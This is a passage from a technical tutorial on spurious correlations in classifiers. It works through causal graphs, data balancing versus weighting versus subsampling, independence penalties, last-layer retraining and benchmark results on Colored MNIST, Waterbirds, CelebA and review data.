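Graph C ($Z \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$, with the label causing the true feature) also meets the condition. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, the appearance of the lungs is independent of the metal token among patients with pneumonia. The one remaining difference from the intervened X-rays is that the token is still associated with the hospital, which is a hidden variable. This is harmless unless the hospital also affects the image in another way, which would be a second spurious feature.

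The two distributions agree only if balancing keeps the original proportion of labels. Balancing can change the proportion of colours, because a perfect intervention can set colour with any frequencies. But no intervention on $Z$ changes $P(Y)$ in these graphs. Li and Xie's subsample has equal numbers of both labels at each predicted value, so it changes $P(Y)$ whenever the original classes were unequal in size.

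For example, suppose 80% of digits have label 0, and shape matches the label for 75% of the digits in each class. A digit from 5 to 9 then has a 43% chance of having label 1. Balancing with equal classes raises this probability to 75%, which changes the best guess from 0 to 1. Randomising the colours would have left the probability at 43%.

### Randomising the feature or randomising the label

The causal graph determines whether balanced data imitate an experiment that assigns labels at random. The comparison to an experiment comes from matching, where the label takes the place of a medical treatment.

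In graph C, balanced data match the data that would result from assigning the label at random. Random assignment removes the arrow from the hidden cause into the label. The true feature then follows the new label with the usual probabilities $P(T \mid Y)$, and $Z$ keeps its distribution $P(Z)$. The result is $P(T \mid Y)\,P(Y)\,P(Z)$, the same as for randomising $Z$. The balanced X-rays therefore match both an experiment that assigns tokens at random and one that assigns pneumonia at random. Equal class sizes also have a causal meaning here, because they correspond to assigning pneumonia with probability 1/2.

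In graph B, by contrast, randomising the label removes the arrow from shape to label but leaves the arrow from label to colour, so the distribution is $P(T)\,P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y)$. For Colored MNIST at $p = 0.1$, colour would still match the label 90% of the time, but shape only 50%. A classifier trained on such data would learn colour alone. Balanced data from graph B therefore match the data from an intervention on the spurious feature, not on the label.

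### Label noise in graph A

The claim of equivalence has a problem under graph A ($Z \leftarrow T \rightarrow Y$). Suppose that the label disagrees with the digit's shape 25% of the time, as in Colored MNIST, but that the colour now copies the shape instead of the label, with a 10% error rate that is independent of the label's errors. Animal photographs labelled by an annotator who makes random mistakes are similar, because the landscape depends on the animal, not the annotator's label. Li and Xie's theory covers this case, since graph A is one of their two graphs and their labels come from a threshold on the true feature, followed by a flip with a fixed probability below one half.

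For 1,000 images with equally common shapes, the four cells look like this:

| Label | Colour | Images | Shape matches label | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 350 | 96.4% | 0.714 |
| 1 | green | 150 | 25% | 1.667 |
| 0 | red | 150 | 25% | 1.667 |
| 0 | green | 350 | 96.4% | 0.714 |

The fourth column shows that the condition fails, because the shapes behind a given label depend on the colour. A green image with label 1 shows either a digit from 5 to 9 in an unusual colour or a digit from 0 to 4 with the wrong label. The first case has a relative frequency of $0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.075$ and the second $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$, so three quarters of these images have the wrong label. Balancing gives each green image with label 1 more than twice the weight of an image in the common cells.

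After balancing, each cell has a quarter of the total weight. Shape then matches the label in $(96.4 + 25)/2 = 61\%$ of the data, an error rate of 39% instead of 25%. Shape matches colour in $(96.4 + 75)/2 = 86\%$, barely less than before. The next table compares this with the two interventions, which set colour or label by a fair coin:

| Data from graph A | Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Shape matches colour |
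|---|---|---|---|
| as gathered | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| balanced | 61% | 50% | 86% |
| colour randomised | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| label randomised | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The balanced data match neither experiment. They agree with the randomised colours only in the middle column, which is the one that balancing controls.

The practitioner could not discover this from the labels and colours alone. Colored MNIST with $p = 0.3$ has the same four cell counts (350, 150, 150 and 350) and so gets the same weights, but there balancing reproduces the intervention exactly. The two cases differ in how the unrecorded true feature is distributed within the cells.

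The size of the problem depends on how noisy the labels are. With colour still copying shape 90% of the time, the figures after balancing are:

| Label noise | Error of the shape rule after balancing | Shape matches colour after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 4% | 54% |
| 5% | 16% | 66% |
| 10% | 26% | 74% |
| 25% | 39% | 86% |

Without label noise, the label determines the shape, so colour adds no information about the shape once the label is known, and the condition holds. But even rare labelling mistakes matter, because they are concentrated in the small cells. At 1% noise, about 8% of the images in those cells have wrong labels. In the animal example, a photograph labelled "cow" with a sandy background is either a cow in an unusual place or a mislabelled camel, and balancing gives extra weight to both.

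In real data, the true feature has more than two values, so noise-free labels no longer guarantee that the balanced and interventional distributions are equal. Suppose one breed of cow lives on pasture and another on dry ground. Breed is part of the true feature, and among photographs of cows it remains associated with the background after balancing. An intervention would remove that association. The animal still determines the label in both distributions, however, so the best classifier is the same.

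### Selection on a common effect

Epidemiologists know this effect from case-control studies, in which researchers compare people who have a disease with people who don't to see who had an earlier exposure, such as smoking. They often match the two groups on a background variable, such as age. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, draw the causal graph with an extra variable for whether a person enters the study. Selection is a common effect of age and disease, so looking only at the selected people creates an association between the two. Matching makes this association equal in size and opposite in direction to the original one. Age and disease then look unrelated in the whole study, but they are still associated among people with the same exposure.

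Colour corresponds to age, shape to the exposure and the label to the disease. In graph A, red goes with label 1 because the digits from 5 to 9 tend to have both. Subsampling keeps a larger share of the images whose colour and label disagree, which creates an association in the other direction, and the two cancel across all digits. Among the digits from 5 to 9 alone, the association through shape is gone and the one from subsampling remains, so green digits have label 1 more often than red ones.

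Suzuki and colleagues contrast this with cohort studies, where researchers match exposed people with unexposed people and then wait to see who falls ill. Matching prevents confounding by the matched variable in these studies because selection does not depend on the outcome. Graph C resembles a cohort study, with the disease as the exposure and the X-ray as the outcome, whereas Graph A resembles a case-control study because the label comes after the true feature.

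Selecting by label can cause large distortions even without matching. Mazaheri and colleagues study datasets that leave out some labels, such as a cancer database without healthy people. In their invented example with three possible outcomes, a standard adjustment for a confounder shows that a treatment lowers the probability of one outcome by 19.5 percentage points. If the data omit one of the other outcomes, the same adjustment makes the treatment appear to raise that probability by 30 points.

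Weighting the images can imitate the intervention in graph A. Shape causes colour in this graph, so the right weight is $P(Z)/P(Z \mid T)$, which is 0.556 for an image whose colour matches its shape and 5 for one whose colour doesn't. Multiplying $P(T,Y)\,P(Z \mid T)$ by this weight gives $P(T,Y)\,P(Z)$, the intervened distribution. But computing the weights requires a record of every training image's shape, and a practitioner with that information could train on shape directly.

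### What a classifier learns from the distorted data

The distortion in graph A need not ruin the classifier. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the label under $Q$. With equally common labels, it takes a simple form in terms of odds, the probability of label 1 divided by the probability of label 0:

$$\text{odds}_Q(Y{=}1 \mid T,Z) = \frac{\text{odds}_P(Y{=}1 \mid T)}{\text{odds}_P(Y{=}1 \mid Z)}.$$

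For a digit from 5 to 9, shape gives odds of 3 to 1. Red gives odds of 7 to 3, and green gives 3 to 7. The probability of label 1 under $Q$ is therefore 0.56 if the digit is red and 0.875 if it is green. For a digit from 0 to 4, the probability is 0.125 if red and 0.44 if green.

These probabilities are all on the correct side of one half, so the most accurate yes/no rule still follows shape and ignores colour. This holds for any label noise below 50%. The probability of label 1 among red images is an average of the probabilities for the two shapes, so colour can never give stronger odds than shape. The rule's error is 39% on the balanced data but 25% on data with randomised colours, which is the lowest any rule can achieve there. A practitioner who measured accuracy on the balanced data would therefore underrate a good classifier.

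On the balanced data, the best probability estimate does use colour. In the original data, as under the intervention, a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.75, whether it is red or green. Balancing has therefore created a reason to use colour. Networks usually train on the log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, so they would tend to learn the probabilities 0.56 and 0.875. On data with randomised colours, these estimates have an average log loss of 0.63, compared with 0.56 for using shape alone and 0.69 for always answering 50%, so about half of the benefit of knowing the shape is lost.

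The yes/no answers don't depend on colour here only because shape has two values. If some digits are hard to read and have label 1 with probability 0.6, their odds from shape are 1.5 to 1. Dividing by the odds from colour gives label 1 a probability of 0.39 for a red digit and 0.78 for a green one, so even the yes/no answer depends on colour for these digits.

### Conditions that guarantee a good classifier

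Makar and colleagues prove that balancing works under assumptions that fit graph C:

- The label and the spurious feature don't cause each other. They are correlated because of something unobserved, such as the place where the data come from.
- The label affects the image only through the true feature, and some function of the image recovers the true feature exactly.
- The training distribution satisfies overlap.
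- Other environments differ only in $P(Z \mid Y)$, the frequency of the spurious feature for each label. In particular, $P(Y)$ stays fixed.

Under these assumptions, their Proposition 1 states that the most accurate predictor for the balanced distribution depends only on the true feature and has the same risk in every environment. No other predictor whose risk is the same in every environment has a lower risk.

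Under $Q$, the spurious feature is independent of the label, and the image contains no information about the label beyond the true feature, so the best predictor is a function of $T$ alone. Its risk depends only on the joint distribution of $T$ and $Y$, which is $P(T \mid Y)\,P(Y)$ in every environment, so its risk is the same in all of them. Every other predictor has at least this much risk under $Q$, which is one of the environments, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk.

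The argument depends only on how the joint distribution factorises, and the Colored MNIST distribution factorises in the same way. The result therefore extends to graph B, but not to graph A with label noise, where $P(T \mid Y,Z)$ depends on $Z$.

Makar and colleagues also checked the result on pictures of gulls and warblers pasted onto water or land. When they trained on data in which bird and background were unrelated, every method they compared, even an ordinary network with no special training penalty, stayed accurate on test sets with different associations between the two.

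Schrouff and colleagues state the requirements without committing to one graph. Their Proposition 4.2 has two conditions on the balanced distribution. The true feature must be independent of the spurious feature given the label, and nothing else in the input may help to predict the label once the true feature is known:

$$T \perp_Q Z \mid Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[Y \mid X] = \mathbb{E}_Q[Y \mid T].$$

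If both hold, the best predictor under $Q$ has the same risk in every environment that differs only in $P(Z \mid Y)$, and it is optimal in each of them.

Corollary 4.3 replaces these with conditions on the original data. Write $R$ for everything in the input other than the true feature. Then it is enough that

$$R \perp_P \{Y, T\} \mid Z \qquad \text{and} \qquad T \perp_P Z \mid Y.$$

The second condition determines whether $Q$ equals the intervened distribution. The first requires that the rest of the image carry no information about the label or the true feature beyond what $Z$ provides. A second spurious feature, or a feature that mixes signals from $Y$ and $Z$, would violate this first condition. Schrouff and colleagues stress that the corollary's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Checking them usually requires knowing the causal graph, because nobody has recorded $T$ and $R$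 separately.

### Balancing does not delete an arrow

People often describe balancing as removing the unwanted connection between $Y$ and $Z$ from the causal graph while leaving the rest alone. Proposition 5.1 in Schrouff and colleagues' paper states that this can be wrong: the balanced distribution need not fit the graph from which one has removed the connection. Their proof consists of counterexamples, and the simplest is the graph

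$$T \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z.$$

This is the graph behind their experiment with Amazon reviews. The text influences whether readers find a review helpful, and a hidden variable affects both the helpfulness label and the meaningless word endings. The true feature and the spurious feature start out independent. With the hidden connection removed they would remain so. But under $Q$,

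$$Q(T \mid Z) = \sum_y P(T \mid Y{=}y, Z)\,P(Y{=}y),$$

and this generally depends on $Z$, because the label is a common effect of the text and the hidden variable. Among reviews with the same label, text and ending are associated. In the original data these associations cancel when one averages over the labels, and balancing changes the proportions in that average. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this with a small simulation. After balancing, a chi-squared test found no evidence of an association between $Y$ and $Z$ ($p = 0.34$), but it did find one between $T$ and $Z$ ($p < 0.0001$).

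An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Half of the texts are good, and half of the reviews have a generous audience, independently of the text. Generous audiences go with ending 1 and strict ones with ending 2. The probability that a review gets the label "helpful" is:

| Text | Ending | Original data | Balanced | Ending randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
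| good | 2 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| poor | 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| poor | 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

For good texts, balancing reduces the difference between the endings from 30 percentage points to 9. It also creates an association between ending and text. Good texts now make up 42% of the reviews with ending 1 and 58% of those with ending 2, instead of half of each.

Makar and colleagues say their results extend to graphs in which the label does not cause the input, as long as the correlation between $Y$ and $Z$ is purely spurious, meaning that neither causes the other. The review graph is such a graph. Their result would hold there for data from a real experiment on the endings, but weighting by label and ending does not produce such data.

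### Two experiments with different graphs

Schrouff and colleagues' two main experiments follow this difference between graphs. The MNIST task with coloured noise follows graph C, and the label matches the digit's true class 98% of the time. Balancing more than doubled accuracy on the worst combination of label and colour. Networks trained on balanced data were about as accurate on balanced data (87.1%) as on new data in which colour and label were unrelated (88.0%), as expected if the two distributions are the same. Among images with the same label, balancing also reduced the difference in the network's average output between the two colours from 0.539 to 0.018.

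On the Amazon reviews, joint balancing also made the model more robust than balancing the classes alone, reducing the difference in output between the two endings from 0.542 to 0.060. But the jointly balanced model was only 57.4% accurate on its own training distribution, compared with 65.8% for the class-balanced model on its own training distribution. Schrouff and colleagues consider this a large loss in performance and conclude that balancing may not lead to an optimal model in such a task.

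However, those two accuracies were measured on different data. The model with balanced classes could use the endings as a spurious clue, which joint balancing is meant to remove. When both models were tested on the same data, with endings unrelated to the label, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate. The comparison therefore shows that balancing made the model more robust, but not that balancing discarded useful information about the text. Combining balancing with a second remedy gives better evidence of that loss.

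### Why a penalty can help before balancing and hurt after it

The second remedy is an independence penalty, such as the one that Makar and colleagues add to the weighted loss to make the network's internal representation similar for both values of $Z$. They minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}^2,$$

where $w_i$ are the balancing weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the representations of examples with $Z=0$ and $Z=1$. It takes the largest difference between the two groups in the average value of any function from a chosen class. With a rich enough class, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

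Such a penalty is safe only if the true feature is independent of the spurious one in the training data. Otherwise it also penalizes the network for using the true feature. In Colored MNIST at $p = 0.1$, 70% of the red digits are from 5 to 9, compared with 30% of the green ones, so a network that used only shape would incur a penalty. After balancing, both proportions are 50%, and the penalty no longer discourages using shape. For this reason, Makar and colleagues apply the weights to the penalty as well as to the loss. They prove that, if the label is a function of the representation and the discrepancy under $Q$ is at most $\tau$, the risk in any other environment exceeds the risk under $Q$ by less than $2\tau$.

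They tested the combination on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the spurious feature. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it:

| Training | Test data like the training data | Sex unrelated to pneumonia |
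|---|---|---|
| no weights, no penalty | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The penalty alone made the model less sensitive to the change of test data, but on data like the training data it scored well below the two models with weights. The model with both weights and the penalty did best when sex was unrelated to pneumonia.

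The advice is reversed for the review graph. Text and ending are independent in the original data, so the penalty can stop the model from using the endings without discouraging it from using the text. Balancing makes them dependent, and the same penalty then destroys information about the text. Schrouff and colleagues trained models with penalties of different strengths and tested them on data with many different associations between ending and label. Medium and high penalties made accuracy nearly the same across all the test sets when the models were trained on the original data, but medium penalties made it vary more when they were trained on balanced data. The models trained on balanced data were also less accurate overall than models trained on the original data with a similar penalty, which is the stronger evidence that balancing had distorted the relation between text and label.

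Another version of the penalty compares representations only among examples with the same label. Balancing does not affect whether this version is safe, since it leaves the distribution within each combination of label and feature unchanged. The two versions require different kinds of independence between $T$ and $Z$:

| Graph | Original data | Balanced data | Among examples with the same label |
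|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | dependent | independent | independent |
| reviews | independent | dependent | dependent |
| A with label noise | dependent | dependent | dependent |

In graphs B and C, penalising differences within each label could therefore replace balancing. It did less well on the X-rays, scoring 0.71 when sex was unrelated to pneumonia. Makar and colleagues suspect that splitting small training batches by label makes the penalty hard to estimate. In graph A with noisy labels, neither version of the penalty is safe on either dataset, because a network that used only the true feature would always be penalised.

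## Training on balanced data: discarding examples or weighting them

Subsampling and weighting both approximate the balanced distribution $Q$. With unlimited data they would favour the same classifier, but on a finite dataset they can produce different networks. A large network can often fit every training example, even the mislabelled ones, and the weights then have much less influence than the formula for $Q$ suggests.

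### Why weights can lose their influence

Code the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $f(x)$ be the network's score for an image, positive if it favours label $+1$. The product $s_i = y_i f(x_i)$ is positive for a correct answer and grows with the network's confidence. The weighted log loss is

$$\sum_i w_i \log(1 + e^{-s_i}).$$

If a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores brings this sum arbitrarily close to zero for any positive weights. The unweighted loss goes to zero in the same way.

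The weights do matter earlier in training. In gradient descent, the usual training method, each example pushes its own score up with a force of $w_i/(1+e^{s_i})$, which is its weight times the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. A discarded example exerts no force at any stage. All scores start near zero, so with the weights of 5 and 0.556 from the 1,000 coloured digits, a rare digit at first pushes nine times as hard as a common one. Once the scores are large, the force is about $e^{-(s_i - \log w_i)}$, so a ninefold weight has the same effect as lowering the score by $\log 9$, or about 2.2, which is large relative to a score of 1 but very small relative to a score of 50.

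Soudry and colleagues proved that if a linear boundary can separate the two classes, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent without regularisation converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Its position depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights, so reweighting examples does not move it, but removing some of the nearest ones can. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally analyse how weights interact with this tendency of gradient descent.

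### Class weights on cats and dogs

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave as the linear theory predicts. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog photographs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They used 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other.

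Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs, but by the end the effect had disappeared for most weightings. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which vary less than single networks. The result was similar when the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could still fit them all.

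When Byrd and Lipton discarded some training examples from one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, a lasting effect that weighting the loss did not undo.

The weights did keep some influence under L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not preserve it. The influence can also take a long time to fade. BERT, a language model that people usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, needed more than 100 before its answers settled under the more extreme weights. The experiments varied only class weights, so they provide no direct evidence about spurious features.

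### Memorising the exceptions

An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit all its training data. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that overparameterisation worsens reliance on a spurious feature because such a model tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples.

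In the set of 1,000 digits, a network that relies on colour has to memorise the 100 digits whose colour disagrees with the label. One that relies on shape has to memorise 250, because a quarter of the labels are noisy. Relying on colour therefore takes less memorisation, and weighting the examples changes neither count. Upsampling doesn't help either, since a network that has memorised an image has also memorised its eight copies. In the balanced subsample of 200 digits, colour still has 100 exceptions but shape has only 50, so relying on shape takes less memorisation.

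Sagawa and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. In CelebA, the label is whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the spurious feature is the person's sex. In Waterbirds, the label is whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the spurious feature is whether the background is water or land. Each combination of label and spurious feature is a group, and the standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

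On CelebA, they weighted all groups equally and varied the width of the network. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit the training data perfectly had a worst-group error above 60%, even though their average error was lower. After subsampling, wider networks did better on both measures. A large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and its average error of 11.1% was about the same as the narrowest network's 11.3%.

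Judging by effective sample size, one would have expected weighting to work better than subsampling, the opposite of the actual result. Equal group weights on CelebA give an effective sample of about 20,000 images, while the balanced subsample has 5,548. But effective sample size measures only how precisely one can estimate a fixed rule's error.

Simulations supported the explanation. Large weighted models did badly on the worst group when 90% of the data was in the majority groups, but did better than small models when the groups were equal in size. Replacing the spurious feature with noise also removed the harm. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for a simplified linear model, the worst-group error can be at least two thirds when there are many noise features to memorise with, and below a quarter when there are none. The proof requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority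 one.

Discarding data can also help when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A large group then contains more extreme examples than a small one, and those examples largely determine the boundary of a maximum-margin classifier. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that cutting all groups to the same size improves the worst-group error under such conditions.

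### Simple balancing on four benchmarks

Subsampling might beat weighting only because nobody tuned the weighted networks properly. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested every method with 50 random settings of its training options and ran each setting five times. They added two language benchmarks: MultiNLI, where negation words correlate with the label "contradiction", and CivilComments, where mentions of a demographic group correlate with the label "toxic".

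They also included two methods that are more complex. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) continually shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss. Just Train Twice repeats the examples that a briefly trained first model got wrong. "Resampled" in the table means resampling by weight. The last column gives the drop in average worst-group accuracy when they allowed only weak regularisation and ruled out early stopping.

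| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 9.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 9.9 |
| Classes subsampled | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 8.5 |
| Classes resampled | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 6.5 |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 1.5 |
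| Groups resampled | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 12 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 |

With careful tuning, subsampling and resampling the groups perform almost equally. But resampling depends heavily on regularisation and early stopping, while subsampling hardly does (last column). Subsampling was also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch against 33 for resampling.

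Group DRO leads on average because of its result on MultiNLI. Few sentences in that dataset contain a negation, so the spurious feature helps with only a small part of the data. Fully balancing the data would still keep only about 4% of the sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the harm from such a strong correction cancels its benefit on MultiNLI.

For all these results, the researchers used a validation set with group labels to choose settings and stopping times. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points with subsampled groups and 17.2 points with resampled ones.

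### What each method gives up

The group sizes in Waterbirds show the trade-off between discarding examples and weighting them. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Idrissi and colleagues' table swaps the names.) Subsampling keeps 56 birds from each group and discards 98% of the landbirds on land, along with most of their variety in species and pose. Weighting keeps every bird but gives each waterbird on land as much weight as 62 landbirds on land, so a single mislabelled bird in the smallest group has a large influence. Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels.

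Which drawback is greater depends on the composition of the groups, as LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They fine-tuned pretrained networks for a long time without early stopping, and they balanced only the classes, as someone without group labels would have to. On CelebA and CivilComments, weighting and upsampling raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then fell to about the level of training without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, such as the blond men in CelebA.

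Subsampling the classes avoided the collapse on CelebA because it keeps every blond man and discards only people with other hair colours. It did harm on Waterbirds, where landbirds are the larger class, because cutting them to the number of waterbirds keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds shown on water.

Their remedy combines the two methods by discarding part of the larger class, for instance until the ratio is 2:1, and resampling to remove the remaining imbalance. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%, with a 2:1 ratio) and CivilComments (77.6%, with 3:1). Plain subsampling was best on CelebA (74.1%).

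LaBonte and colleagues also varied model size, from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models gained up to 12 points of worst-group accuracy, even when they fitted all the training data. With an unsuitable method or none, increasing model size either made no difference or reduced worst-group accuracy. Overparameterisation is therefore not harmful in itself, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' results on subsampled data.

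### Early stopping

Stopping early helps weighting because the weights have most of their influence at the start of training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. In ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it improved on all four digits together by about step 70. In their mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. Weights equalise these times but do not change the final result. Their analysis concerns rare classes, not spurious features.

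Idrissi and colleagues offer another explanation, that early-stopped resampling resembles subsampling because a briefly trained network has trained on only part of the common groups. On CelebA, one epoch of group-balanced draws covers about 44% of the images of people without blond hair, while each image of a blond man appears about 29 times. (They give 44% for three epochs, but their formula gives it for one.) This cannot be the whole explanation, because their best resampled CelebA model trained for about six epochs, enough to cover about 97% of the common images.

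### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. In last-layer retraining, the practitioner trains the whole network as usual, freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer on held-out data. The original version, called deep feature reweighting, uses held-out data in which all groups are the same size. It can work only if the earlier layers have learned the true feature as well as the spurious one.

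Training those layers on unbalanced data may even help. *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?* (Obuchi and Tanaka, 2024) analyses a toy model with classes of unequal size, in which the best features come from training without resampling or weighting.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining seemed to work even on unbalanced held-out data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the first-stage training data and the held-out data. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. The benefit therefore comes mainly from balancing rather than from the two-stage procedure.

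They also found that the retrained layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. Training in practice may therefore not reach the limit where example weights stop mattering.

A last layer also has fewer parameters, so it often cannot fit all the held-out examples, and then weights never lose their influence. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for this case, assuming bell-shaped classes and a squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and the common class, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error is

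$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

With plenty of data, $\delta$ is close to zero and the formula reduces to the usual ratio of class sizes. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, $\rho$ is 7 instead of the usual 4. For the class separation in one of the paper's simulations, weighting with this value gives an error of 5.5% on each class, compared with 9.1% after subsampling. The two methods perform equally well when data are plentiful. If $\delta$ is at least $2\pi_+$, no finite weight equalises the errors on the two classes.

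Sagawa and colleagues found the reverse for large networks. The result depends on whether the model can fit its training data. Stromberg and colleagues studied unequal classes without a spurious feature, so their formula gives at most a starting point for group weights.

### Data pruning

Data pruning also discards examples, but chooses them by a score, such as how hard each example is to learn, instead of at random. Keeping only the hardest images changes what a typical green digit with label 1 looks like, so the result is no longer $Q$, even if every group has the right size.

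In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) tested two popular pruning methods and found that both fail when many labels are wrong. This especially matters for spurious features, because mislabelled examples collect in the smallest groups and can be hard to learn.

Pruning could still work by changing what a network learns first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a model whose output is the sum of one part for the true feature and one for each spurious feature. How fast each part grows at first depends on the feature's strength and the dataset's statistics. If the relevant statistic is the average agreement between feature and label, deleting examples until colour and label are unrelated stops the colour part from growing at first. Weighting the examples to remove that relationship would have the same initial effect.

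Examples have to be discarded before training. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers trained networks on data with a few spurious examples, then removed those examples and trained for another 70 epochs, the same length as the original training. The networks still depended on the spurious pattern about as much as before.

### Results from 2026

Recent comparisons have not shown either approach to be better in general. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO usually corrected more than balanced last-layer retraining but took more computation. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), balanced last-layer retraining reached 85.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with a published figure of 88.3%. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20%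 to 95% across the four pretrained networks in that study, so the choice of network may matter more than whether one uses weighting or subsampling.

Balancing does not always help. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) includes four comparisons in which the worst group scored 0.1 to 1.8 points lower with resampling than with ERM.

Knowing the groups still helps. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a fully trained network to find likely minority examples without group labels, then gives them more weight in a second round of training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were used.

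### What to measure before choosing

The most useful diagnostic is a plot of accuracy on the rare groups during training. If accuracy approaches 100% on the training data while falling on the validation data, the network is memorising rare examples. Subsampling, earlier stopping or stronger regularisation may then help. If the model cannot fit the training data, as often happens with a retrained last layer, weighting is usually the better choice because it uses all the examples.

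The validation set needs group labels and enough examples in its smallest group to estimate that group's accuracy precisely. With 100 examples and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, more than twice the gap between subsampling and resampling groups on Waterbirds. Reducing it to one point takes about 1,300 examples. Each random subsample discards different images, so it also helps to train on several of them to see how much the result varies.

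Subsampling and weighting can be combined. A practitioner can keep one, two, four or eight times as many examples in each common group as in the smallest, use weights to correct the remaining imbalance, and compare worst-group accuracy. If accuracy rises as more common examples are kept, subsampling was discarding useful variety, but if it falls, the weights are not preventing the model from relying on the spurious feature. When the smallest group has only 56 images, a practitioner can first check their labels by hand in a few minutes.

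## Using a trained predictor when the spurious feature is unlabelled

The balancing methods so far need $Z$ to be recorded for every training example, and often it isn't. Li and Xie's Feature Matching Intervention (FMI) uses the predictions of an ordinary classifier instead. A network trained by ERM on Colored MNIST mostly predicts 1 for red digits and 0 for green ones, so its predicted label $\hat f$ can stand in for the colour. FMI balances the true label against $\hat f$ and trains a second network on the balanced data.

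### The FMI algorithm

With two classes, the balanced data must satisfy

$$Q(Y{=}0 \mid \hat f{=}0) = Q(Y{=}1 \mid \hat f{=}0) = Q(Y{=}0 \mid \hat f{=}1) = Q(Y{=}1 \mid \hat f{=}1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Knowing the predicted label then gives no information about the true one. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Update the first network on the whole batch, as in ordinary training.
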